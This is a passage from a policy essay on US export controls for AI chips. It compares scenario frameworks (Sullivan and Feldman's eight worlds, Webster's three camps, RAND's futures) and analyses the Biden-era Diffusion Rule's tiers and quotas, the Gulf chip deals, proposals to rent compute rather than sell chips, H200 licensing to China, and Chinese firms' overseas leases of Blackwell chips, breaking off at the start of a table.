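To use the matrix, officials start by choosing a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether a proposed policy makes sense in it. Next they look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. Then they hedge by looking for policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed, and by identifying those that would do damage if the base case were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman want the government to have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of movement between worlds, such as how quickly rivals replicate a new capability, and update each world's odds.

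The essay does not take a particular policy through all these steps, so here is an example. Suppose an official thinks World Seven is most likely and is considering whether to sell China more advanced chips. The sale makes sense in World Seven, the base case, because controls achieve little there. But it looks dangerous in World One, where the chips could help China reach superintelligence first, and it is hard to reverse. The official might well keep the controls as insurance against World One.

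Sullivan's own position is similar. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said he plans on the basis that transformative AI within a couple of years is possible but far from certain. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he goes further and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. He still wants tight controls on advanced chips for China, and wants American cloud services, chip designs and standards to spread through the rest of the world.

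He also responds to the objection that controls backfire because they push China to make its own chips. He points out that Chinese leaders had made this a top priority and spent heavily on it before the controls existed. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they may have sped it up by protecting Huawei's home market, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) uses the same essay to argue for looser controls. In December 2025, President Trump announced he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, a decision Sullivan called "nuts". The commentary argues in response that strict controls made sense only if superintelligence was close, and that progress had instead levelled off.

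This leaves out half the matrix. The commentary pairs superintelligence only with AI that is hard to copy, which omits Worlds Three and Four, and it treats bounded AI as a reason to relax controls, although Sullivan and Feldman would keep them in World Five. Less than two months later, Anthropic disclosed what Mythos Preview could do, which weakened the commentary's claim about progress. Its better argument is that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with strong coding abilities entirely on Chinese chips. If others can do the same, Chinese chips make catching up easy and chip controls useless.

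The disagreement shows a weakness in starting from a base case. People who disagree about the future will choose different base cases, and the matrix was supposed to help them get past that disagreement. With eight worlds, even the most likely may be improbable. If World Seven had a 25 percent chance and no other world had more than 15 percent, World Seven would be the natural base case, but a plan built around it would have a 75 percent chance of starting from the wrong world.

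Robust Decision Making, as Lempert and colleagues describe it, avoids this because it does not start from a best estimate. A base case has practical advantages, since a government has to write one budget and give its licensing officers one set of instructions. Sullivan and Feldman's later steps also correct for some of the risk. But if officials design a policy for one world and only then check it against the others, they may never think of an option that is second best everywhere, such as renting in the invented Gulf state example.

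### Missing payoffs and fixed categories

The official who kept the controls as insurance did not know whether they were worth keeping. The answer depends on how likely World One is, how much the chips would help China there, and how much the lost sales would cost in World Seven. Sullivan and Feldman provide no payoffs, so nobody can calculate regret from their matrix. Counting the worlds in which a policy works is a poor substitute, because a missed sale in World Eight then counts as much as a lost war in World One.

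Sullivan and Feldman ask policymakers to think in probabilities, which is hard with eight worlds. If the three questions that define the worlds were independent, an official could estimate three probabilities and multiply them. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China's decision to race to depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it expects catching up to be. The official therefore needs seven estimates, and the eighth follows because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

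Each question also has only two answers. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that reality is a spectrum, and suggest handling the middle ground with probabilities. If China invests moderately in the frontier, for example, they would raise the odds that it follows closely or unexpectedly closes the gap. This works less well for some other questions, such as how long rivals need to catch up. If they always needed a year, Washington could plan a six-month pause for safety testing. If they were equally likely to need one month or two years, the average delay would be about the same, but there would be an even chance that they caught up during the pause.

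Some parts of a technology may also be easy to copy while others are hard. In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026) expects some AI capabilities to become cheap commodities while shortages of compute and data hold back others. The training cost of leading models has been rising two- to threefold a year, which keeps most countries from building their own.

A country that copies a model still needs chips to run it, so controls might limit how much China can use AI even when they do not limit what its AI can do. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, put a version of this argument to Sullivan, in which the United States would run ten times as many AI workers as China. Sullivan did not adopt it, saying that he did not know how AI workers fitted in and that he wanted the controls in order to stay ahead at the frontier.

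Another question could separate models from chips, but every extra question with two answers doubles the number of worlds, to 16 and then 32. Sullivan and Feldman expect people to revise the matrix. If superintelligence came within reach, for instance, the question would change from whether it was possible to whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. Scenario planners have long argued about such grids. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (2014), Ramirez and Wilkinson found that even planners of the same school interpret the simpler four-box version differently, and they warn that it is less simple than it looks.

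The matrix also shares a problem with the invented payoff table, because export controls help determine which future occurs. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that tightening or loosening controls can make catching up harder or easier, at least on the margins. Yet they fix how easy catching up is before asking whether controls are useful. An official who finds that copying is easy might conclude that controls are pointless, even though copying may be easy partly because earlier controls were weak. Or strict controls may have pushed China to build its own chips. These explanations call for opposite policies, and the ease of copying does not show which is true.

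### Webster's three camps

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, uses a simpler scheme. Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, divides the experts into three camps:

- *Sprinters* expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Webster defines as human-level intelligence, very soon. They think the first country to get it will have an enduring and probably permanent advantage. They would hoard advanced chips and restrict China's access to them.
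- *Marathoners* expect AI to spread unevenly from industry to industry. They care more about using models than about training the best one, and would build a long-term network of partners, including India.
- *Skeptics* think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and worry about an investment bubble. They think chip controls may be counterproductive, because they would be happy to see China waste its money on AI.

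Webster argues that the United States should follow the marathoners "for now", because AI is already too useful for the skeptics to be right and AGI looked unlikely in the near term when he wrote. He calls this approach a natural hedge because Washington could scale its efforts up or down later. It resembles Sullivan and Feldman's base case with reversible policies, which also depends on a forecast.

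The other camps could hedge too, though less easily. Sprinters could share the cost of data centres with allies and loosen chip controls on the Middle East, but this might give Chinese companies access to the chips. If the sprint failed, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps cancelled a new fighter aircraft or submarine to pay for it. Skeptics could do little except watch for signs that they were wrong.

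Webster doubts that watching would be enough, because people recognise progress in AI late. He notes that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI system, fell 280-fold in less than two years. Late recognition is also a problem for the marathoners, who can start sprinting only if they notice in time that a sprint has begun. Even then, building data centres and power stations takes years. Webster suggests that they prepare in advance to build a very large AGI data centre, which would shorten the wait at some cost.

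Webster also lists measures that make sense whichever camp is right, including attracting skilled workers, expanding energy supplies, being careful with tariffs on trusted partners, and increasing cooperation between AI companies and the security services. The list does not include chip controls. None of the camps expects AI to be both overwhelmingly powerful and easy to copy, so a government that followed Webster's scheme could overlook World Three.

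### RAND's eight futures and the risk of war

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) also describe eight futures in the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, but they assume AGI is possible and will be transformative. Several countries or companies race closely in half of the futures, and one leads in the other half. For each half they consider four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. They tested and revised the futures through 26 interviews with AI researchers, former policymakers and others, and selected them for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.

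Denying chips to rivals has very different results across these futures. In one, it helps a coalition of democracies pull ahead. In "The New '90s", the United States becomes dominant, and chip denial may be why China can't gather enough compute. In "Cold War 2", the two countries try to deny each other resources but still end up with roughly equal AGI. Controls fail completely in "The Wild Frontier", RAND's closest equivalent to World Three. Other producers soon make advanced chips, and AGI reaches criminals and political radicals.

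Pavel and colleagues do not recommend specific policies, and their futures could not show whether denial is wise, because each scenario's definition includes its outcome. Denial succeeds in "The New '90s" because they wrote a future in which the United States wins. Sullivan and Feldman leave the outcome of each world open, so their matrix is better suited to testing a policy. The RAND futures are more useful for finding ways a policy could go wrong.

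The most serious of these is war. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees the United States pulling ahead while American controls deny it the chips it needs. Its leaders fear permanent inferiority and losing power, so they take drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American economic sanctions. They note that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it.

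Labenz raised the same comparison with Sullivan, who rejected it. Sullivan said he had seen no evidence that China had decided it must go to war over chips. He also said that restricting the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment is much narrower than an oil embargo. He thought the argument contradicted itself, because people who say the controls could provoke a war also tend to say the controls do not work.

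The two claims are consistent if they are about different futures. Controls could fail in World Seven and still provoke an attack in World One, where China would have the most reason to fear falling behind permanently. Sullivan's point about narrow controls also applies better to the restrictions of 2025 than to World One, where he and Feldman would tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain. They discuss accidents and unintended escalation in that world and suggest an agreement with China to slow development, but do not discuss whether the controls themselves might lead China to attack.

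## Rationing chips by country: the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf agreements

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule on how many advanced chips each country could have. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper (Heim, 2025), describes three "seemingly competing objectives" behind it: keeping the lead in AI, managing the security risks, and letting useful technology spread. Officials tried to serve all three by giving close allies broad access to chips, denying them to China, and allowing most other countries a limited supply with conditions attached.

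### Tiers, quotas and trusted operators

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), written by the Commerce Department's export-control office, put countries into three groups, usually called tiers:

- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips for use there without limit.
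- The bottom tier was China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials would presume that an application should fail.
- The middle tier was everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

A company's tier depended on where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered, so a Chinese firm could not escape the limits by opening a German subsidiary.

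The quotas were in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export rules. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translated them into the advanced chips of the time, which works out at about 15,800 TPP each. A chip twice as fast would use up a quota twice as quickly. A middle-tier country could receive chips by several routes:

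| Route | Limit | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government signed an agreement with Washington | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country for 2025–27 | 100,000 |
| Approved "national" operator | 5.064 billion TPP per company per country by 2027 | 320,000 |
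| Approved "universal" operator | 7 percent of the company's own computing power per country | Depends on the company |

The last two routes were for data-centre companies that had passed a security review. A company from the top or middle tier could apply to be a national operator, which required a separate authorisation for each country. Its limit would start at about 40,000 chips in early 2025 and rise every quarter. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), officials set these limits one generation behind what they thought the most advanced models would need.

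Only companies based in top-tier countries could become universal operators, which could build in many countries under one authorisation. These operators could place at most 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7 percent in any single country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

### How an American company could exceed a country's quota

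In a middle-tier country that has no agreement with Washington, ministries, banks and local cloud companies can obtain a combined total of about 50,000 chips under ordinary licences, after which officials refuse further applications. If the country's government signs an agreement, the limit can rise to 100,000.

If an American cloud company owns the equivalent of two million of these chips and becomes a universal operator, it can put 7 percent of them, or 140,000, in the same country. That is almost three times the basic quota, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that approved operators' chips do not count against the quota. Two more operators of the same size could bring the total from American operators to 420,000.

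The percentages tie growth abroad to growth at home. Once the company reaches its 7 percent limit, it has to add 93,000 chips elsewhere for every 7,000 it adds in that country. A smaller company gains much less from universal status, because it would need to own about 714,000 chips in total to place even 50,000 in one middle-tier country.

Small orders could also add up, since thirty unrelated buyers who each took the maximum allowed would bring in about 51,000 chips a year without a licence and without using the quota. Buyers had to certify that they had stayed within their limit, and sellers had to report shipments of roughly 200 chips or more. But officials would still have had to notice if several of the buyers were front companies for the same owner.

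The national quota therefore limited large buyers that had not passed a security review. A country could far exceed the quota if it accepted American operators or its own companies met American conditions.

### Security conditions and model weights

Under those conditions, operators had to meet the standard that the American government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and pay for an outside audit every year. They had to vet staff, guard against tampering and keep servers in windowless rooms. They also had to show that they did not depend on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment and had no ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies.

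Operators would report twice a year how many chips they had and where. National operators also had to list their customers and explain how they would prove that chips had stayed in the country. One suggested method was to time signals between the chips and nearby secure servers, since signals from a chip that had been moved far away would take too long to arrive. Inspectors could visit to check records, and an operator that broke the terms could lose its authorisation.

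The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Officials would normally refuse requests to send these weights to companies based outside the top tier. Top-tier companies could keep them in a middle-tier country if the site was secure enough. Approved operators needed special permission to train such models in middle-tier countries or for companies based there, but not to fine-tune existing ones (adjust them with further training) or run them for customers.

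Models with published weights were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. If developers anywhere, including in China, had published the weights of stronger models, the control would have covered fewer American ones. This resembles the stated triggers that Robust Decision Making recommends, since the control would have loosened if copying proved easy and stayed in force if a few laboratories pulled far ahead. Officials would still have needed a reliable way to compare models, for which the rule relied on widely used benchmarks.

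### What the rule protected and what it cost

If advanced AI is a superweapon, the rule would have kept the largest training runs in the United States and allied countries. No middle-tier government could have secretly bought enough chips to reach the frontier, and model weights in approved data centres abroad would have been harder to steal. Considerable risk would have remained, because a national operator could still have held 320,000 chips by 2027, and a one-generation lag might not have been enough protection if AI was improving itself.

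If advanced AI is a general-purpose technology, the rule would have preserved much of the trade. Universities and hospitals in the middle tier could have placed small orders freely, and businesses there could have used American models running in local data centres. The burden would have fallen mainly on countries that wanted a large AI industry of their own, which would have had to accept foreign operators or American inspections, or look for another supplier.

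Only the middle tier hedged between the two forecasts. Washington bet that the 18 allies in the top tier could be trusted with AI even if it proved to be a superweapon, and it accepted losing sales to China, in the bottom tier, even if AI proved to be a general-purpose technology like electricity. The rule therefore depended heavily on putting countries in the right tiers.

### Objections from partners and industry

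Partners objected first to the tiers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Turkel reports in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, a Hudson Institute commentary, that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO allies outside the top tier, complained that the rule "risks creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". A company could buy chips freely for a data centre in Finland but would need a licence or an authorisation to put a large number in Estonia. The security benefit is hard to see, since the three Baltic states are among the countries most wary of Russia and China.

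Turkel also lists the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, among critics who thought the system unrealistic and unenforceable. Its members stood to lose sales, but they also knew the distribution network that officials would have to police. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counted about 150 middle-tier countries. It predicted that the limits would reduce demand for American chips and encourage these countries to build computing industries without American chips.

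Defenders replied that the conditions would have the opposite effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argued that the operator programme would keep American and allied firms as the preferred builders of data centres and give middle-tier companies a reason to move away from Chinese technology. The White House pointed out that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no licence.

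A few enormous orders can contain more chips than thousands of small ones, which weakens the White House's point. The large buyers are also the ones with enough money to finance a Chinese alternative. China's shortage of advanced chips gave the rule's defenders a better argument, but the rule ended before that argument could be tested.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which the Commerce Department called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (Cooper 2025, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). The department formally rescinded most of it, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

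### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration turned to bargaining with one country at a time, close to the strategy Winter-Levy called leverage. In the same week of May 2025, it announced agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the main figures for both. The Emirati plan included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi deal included agreements between companies for more than $80 billion of AI investment in both directions.

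The Emirati figure, which would apply every year, was ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for three years. Licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the administration approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or their equivalent, to each country's leading AI company, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on The Wall Street Journal and Datacenter Dynamics. The GB300 is newer and much faster than the chips in the White House's estimates, and 35,000 of them would have exceeded the basic quota even if each counted as only two of those chips.

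In July 2026 the UAE moved ahead of Saudi Arabia in access to American AI chips. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the Commerce Department had let the Emirati government and a list of approved companies receive AI chips without individual licences. The list includes the AI company G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies operating in the UAE, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. The department cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, as well as its trade and investment. The UAE moved into a new export category, which does not include Saudi Arabia, and became the only country in it that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes.

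Ownership of the sites is mixed. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster within the larger campus, and its chief executive hopes to make AI services an export industry, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). American companies can also build their own data centres in the UAE. In Saudi Arabia, the main buyer is Humain, which is owned by the state's Public Investment Fund. In October 2026 it planned another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

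The security terms are harder to assess than the quantities, and the governments were still working them out when CNAS published its report in July 2025. ServerNews reports that G42 had already agreed to give up its dealings with China in return for American technology while preparing for its earlier deal with Microsoft. The July 2026 change kept the bans on passing chips to China and other prohibited users, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. But G42 no longer has to justify each shipment to a licensing officer.

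The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy, which is a payment for access to the chips and does nothing to keep them secure. The investment could be a good return on low-risk exports if advanced AI is a general-purpose technology, but if it is a superweapon, no plausible investment would make up for a lost lead.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and the investment firm MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced it. Still, the conflict of interest matters for enforcement, because conditions have little effect unless Washington is willing to cut off a customer who breaks them.

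### What had arrived by late 2026

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that by December 2026 the developers had finished the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity, or 4 percent of the planned five gigawatts. Other Emirati projects were also receiving chips. In August, Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026).

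War has complicated the rest of the plan. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later the Iranian armed forces named Stargate as a target, in a video with a map showing it beside an air base used by American aircraft. According to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), the Emiratis now intend to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

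Export conditions deal mostly with theft and diversion rather than physical attack. If advanced AI is a superweapon, the risk of attack would be serious, because an enemy could destroy part of America's computing power without attacking the United States. Dispersing the chips would make them harder to bomb but give inspectors more sites to visit.

### Keeping the strongest compute at home

CNAS supported the Gulf partnerships but wanted the United States generally to keep control of the most capable computing infrastructure and supply partners with "subfrontier" compute, meaning less than the most advanced AI requires. Australia and the United Kingdom, as close allies, would instead become frontier partners and help make up for American shortages of energy and building permits. Safeguards would ensure that neither Gulf state overtook the United States in AI. Washington would also promote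 useful AI applications abroad, hoping that partners would then feel less need for their own frontier data centres.

This might keep a partner roughly two years behind the leading laboratories if it has an eighth of the compute that today's best model required. According to CNAS, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so the partner could match today's best model after three halvings, or two years. The leading laboratories would have moved on by then, and the gap would persist as long as the ratio between their compute and the partner's held and better training methods kept spreading.

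A two-year lead would leave time for the safety pause that Aschenbrenner wanted. If AI is instead a general-purpose technology, the partner would lose much less from the delay, because most businesses take years to make full use of a new model. The proposal is therefore a plausible hedge under both forecasts.

It is weaker against dangers that arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. If a model can already break into power grids, a two-year delay gives defenders time to prepare but does not keep the capability from the partner. A data centre too small to train the best model may also be large enough to run thousands of copies of a stolen one.

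The limit also has to change as the frontier advances. The Diffusion Rule fixed its quarterly limits for national operators through 2027, so they would have been too loose if progress had slowed and too strict if it had sped up. Negotiated agreements can be more flexible, but a five-gigawatt campus is hard to call subfrontier. CNAS itself warned that nondemocratic countries with cheap energy and few building restrictions could surpass the United States in compute if they faced no safeguards.

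### Enforcing conditions after delivery

Washington can enforce almost any condition before chips are delivered, because it can block the shipment. G42's break with China shows how much a buyer may concede at that stage. Once the chips arrive, Washington's main remaining penalty is to withhold the next shipment. Under the Diffusion Rule, officials could have revoked an operator's authorisation and refused it new licences, but they could not have retrieved chips from a foreign data centre.

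An agreement to supply chips every year gives Washington more influence than a single large sale, because the buyer keeps needing shipments that Washington can withhold. This is especially true while chips improve quickly and old ones lose value. The Diffusion Rule generally limited ordinary chip licences to one year. Washington gave up some of this influence with its July 2026 decision on the UAE. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration about companies such as G42. Washington could still reverse the decision, but it would have to downgrade an ally publicly, whereas before it could simply delay a licence.

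Rules on where chips are located should be fairly easy to check. Inspectors can count the chips, and signal timing can show roughly whether they have moved. If any are missing, Washington can stop further sales, though those chips may already be in China.

Rules on who uses the chips are harder to enforce, because a Chinese customer can rent computing power in Abu Dhabi without moving any chips. The best evidence of who is using them is the operator's records. An American operator is directly subject to American law and can close the customer's account at once. If the operator is G42 or Humain, Washington has to rely on reports from a company whose government may want to keep the customer. Limits on training raise the same problem, although a very large training run would be harder to hide because it occupies so many chips for so long.

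Protection of model weights has to work the first time. The Diffusion Rule's annual audits and limits on how quickly data could leave a system were useful because they could reveal weak security before anyone exploited it.

Seizure of the chips by the host government is the hardest risk to prevent. The Diffusion Rule required operators to have procedures against seizure, but a company cannot stop a state from taking over a data center on its own territory. The United States could respond by withholding new chips and technical support, but this would matter more after a few years than in the first months of a crisis. To rule out seizure, it would have to keep the chips at home and rent access to them.

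## Renting computing power in place of selling chips

On 11 August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market. Four days later, RAND's commentary *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that the arrangement gave up leverage, and proposed that American companies keep the chips and rent Chinese customers access to them over a network. The same reasoning applies to chip sales to partner countries.

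### The case for keeping the hardware

A company that sells a chip loses control of it on delivery. A cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft keeps the chip in its own data centre, and customers send in programs and data and get back results. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares selling chips to selling a generator, whose maker has no say over what it powers, and renting out computing power to running an electricity utility.

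According to RAND's commentary, this control would be useful in several ways. The supplier could shut off access at any time if relations worsened or a threat appeared. It could check its customers for links to the Chinese military, and customers would find it harder to pass computing power on to others. Each renewal would be a chance to bargain, whereas chip buyers come back only every three or four years. The United States would also earn money twice, when Nvidia sold the chip to the cloud company and when the cloud company rented it out.

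Renewals provide leverage only if contracts are short, and Chinese customers have been signing long ones. Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) that much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand will serve Chinese companies that have reserved it for five to seven years. Those customers will renegotiate less often than if they had bought the chips. Short contracts would restore the leverage, but a data-centre owner that has borrowed to buy chips will want long-term tenants.

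The second income is also smaller than it seems. Nvidia gets paid for the chip no matter who rents it, so a Chinese tenant adds only the rent. While chips are scarce, an American tenant might have paid about as much.

### What each form of supply lets the supplier withdraw

Renting out computing power is one of four main ways to supply AI to another country. The others are selling chips outright, selling only older chips or limited numbers of them, and offering a finished model as a service. The four differ most in what the supplier can take back if it changes its mind.

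| Form of supply | What the supplier can still withdraw | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Future chips, repairs and software updates | The chips and every model trained on them |
| Older or capped chips | The same | The same, but with less computing power |
| Rented compute | The chips, and with them any service running there | Models and data already copied elsewhere |
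| Finished model as a service | The model itself | Answers already received, which can help to train an imitation |

Once chips are sold, the supplier can withdraw very little. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country some of its newest chips are in, but Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that it cannot switch a chip off. Capping a sale limits the possible damage in advance but does not let the supplier withdraw more later, so officials have to choose the right cap before they know whether advanced AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology.

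A hosted model gives the supplier the most control, because the weights never leave the supplier's computers. If the supplier closes the account, the customer loses the model at once, as foreign users of two Anthropic models found in June 2026. A hosted model may be enough for a hospital that needs help reading scans, but it is a poor substitute for chips if the customer wants to build its own models, as a government seeking a national AI industry would.

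### Capped sales and the sliding scale

The H20 deal was part of a broader change in how Washington limited chip sales to China. *Back to the Future*, a note from the American research firm Rhodium Group, distinguishes two approaches. Under the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" controls, China could not buy chips above a fixed level of performance, so its disadvantage would grow as American chips improved. Under a "sliding scale", the limit rises as Chinese chips improve, which lets Nvidia keep competing with Huawei for Chinese customers.

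Rhodium doubts that a sliding scale would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. After three years of controls, they had good reason to prepare for the next ban whatever Washington offered them. The scale also gives them a reason to support Huawei, since each improvement in Chinese chips pushes Washington to release a better American one.

In January 2026 the administration went further and began considering H200 licences case by case. According to Tang and Tran, the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. An exporter had to certify that its sales would not delay American orders and that total shipments to China would stay below half of equivalent shipments to American users. It also had to identify the chips' users, including remote users, and prevent unauthorised access. The chips had to pass through an American laboratory for testing, which also let Washington collect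 a 25 percent tariff.

Most of these terms depend on what happens inside China, which makes them less strict than they look. Tang and Tran point out that a buyer can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide the real user. Only the volume limit and the testing take effect while the United States still has the chips.

The volume limit was loose. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Phillips-Robins and Tan put the possible total as high as two million. They accept that the administration wants to export chips and propose a stricter way to do it.

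They would peg quality to the best chip that China produces in commercial quantities. The H200 would have failed this test, because it had about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory). They would also cap quantity, and suggest letting the American advantage over China in total computing power, which they put at roughly 10 to 1, fall no lower than about 8 or 9 to 1.

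For example, suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. At a target of 8 to 1, China may have 12.5 units, so American companies can sell it 2.5. If Chinese factories make 2 more units, permitted sales fall to 0.5. The quantity cap therefore partly answers Rhodium's objection, because if Huawei makes progress, China could buy better American chips but fewer of them.

The ratio is hard to measure. Phillips-Robins and Tan think it lies between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If the target is 9 to 1, a current ratio of 9 to 1 would permit no sales, while a ratio of 12 to 1 would let China's compute grow by a third. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips, according to the administration, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend deciding in advance which error would be worse and setting the ratio accordingly,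 which is close to choosing by regret.

A national ratio is also a poor measure of the largest single project. If five American laboratories shared 90 units equally, each would have 18. If the Chinese government put all its 10 units into one project, that project would have more than half as much as any of them, despite a national disadvantage of 9 to 1. That would matter a great deal if advanced AI were a superweapon. It would hardly matter if AI were a general-purpose technology, because total compute is a better guide to how many businesses can use it.

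### Beijing's limit on American sales

China ended up imposing the tighter cap. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. The approved customers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

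Few of the chips reached mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, found about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's new interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

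The capped sale has therefore earned much less than its supporters hoped and helped Chinese AI less than its critics feared. It may still help Chinese AI more, because Beijing could admit the stored chips whenever it decides it needs them, and Washington would then have few ways to limit their use.

### Two leases and the models they could train

While the two governments argued over chip sales, Chinese companies were already renting better chips than the H200. One was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, it gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, and lawyers considered the arrangement entirely legal.

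PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China* traces the chips from Nvidia to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres sold the chips, in 32 racks, to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, and they were located in Indonesia.

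Tencent's lease is much larger. Tan describes it as a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Tencent may have fewer, since the Financial Times, quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips*, reported that the contracts cover "a significant portion" of the 15,000 Blackwell chips held by the provider, Datasection. Some of the chips are probably B300s, a newer model, because DIGITIMES reported that Datasection was installing 10,000 B300s in Sydney and had ordered 5,000 B200s separately.

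A rough calculation shows how much computation these leases could provide. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, and a B300 is about as fast. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that they achieve 40 percent of that speed. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, each chip performs about 7 × 10^21 operations. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the totals below. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was arranging the third lease in Malaysia, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

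| Customer and location | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
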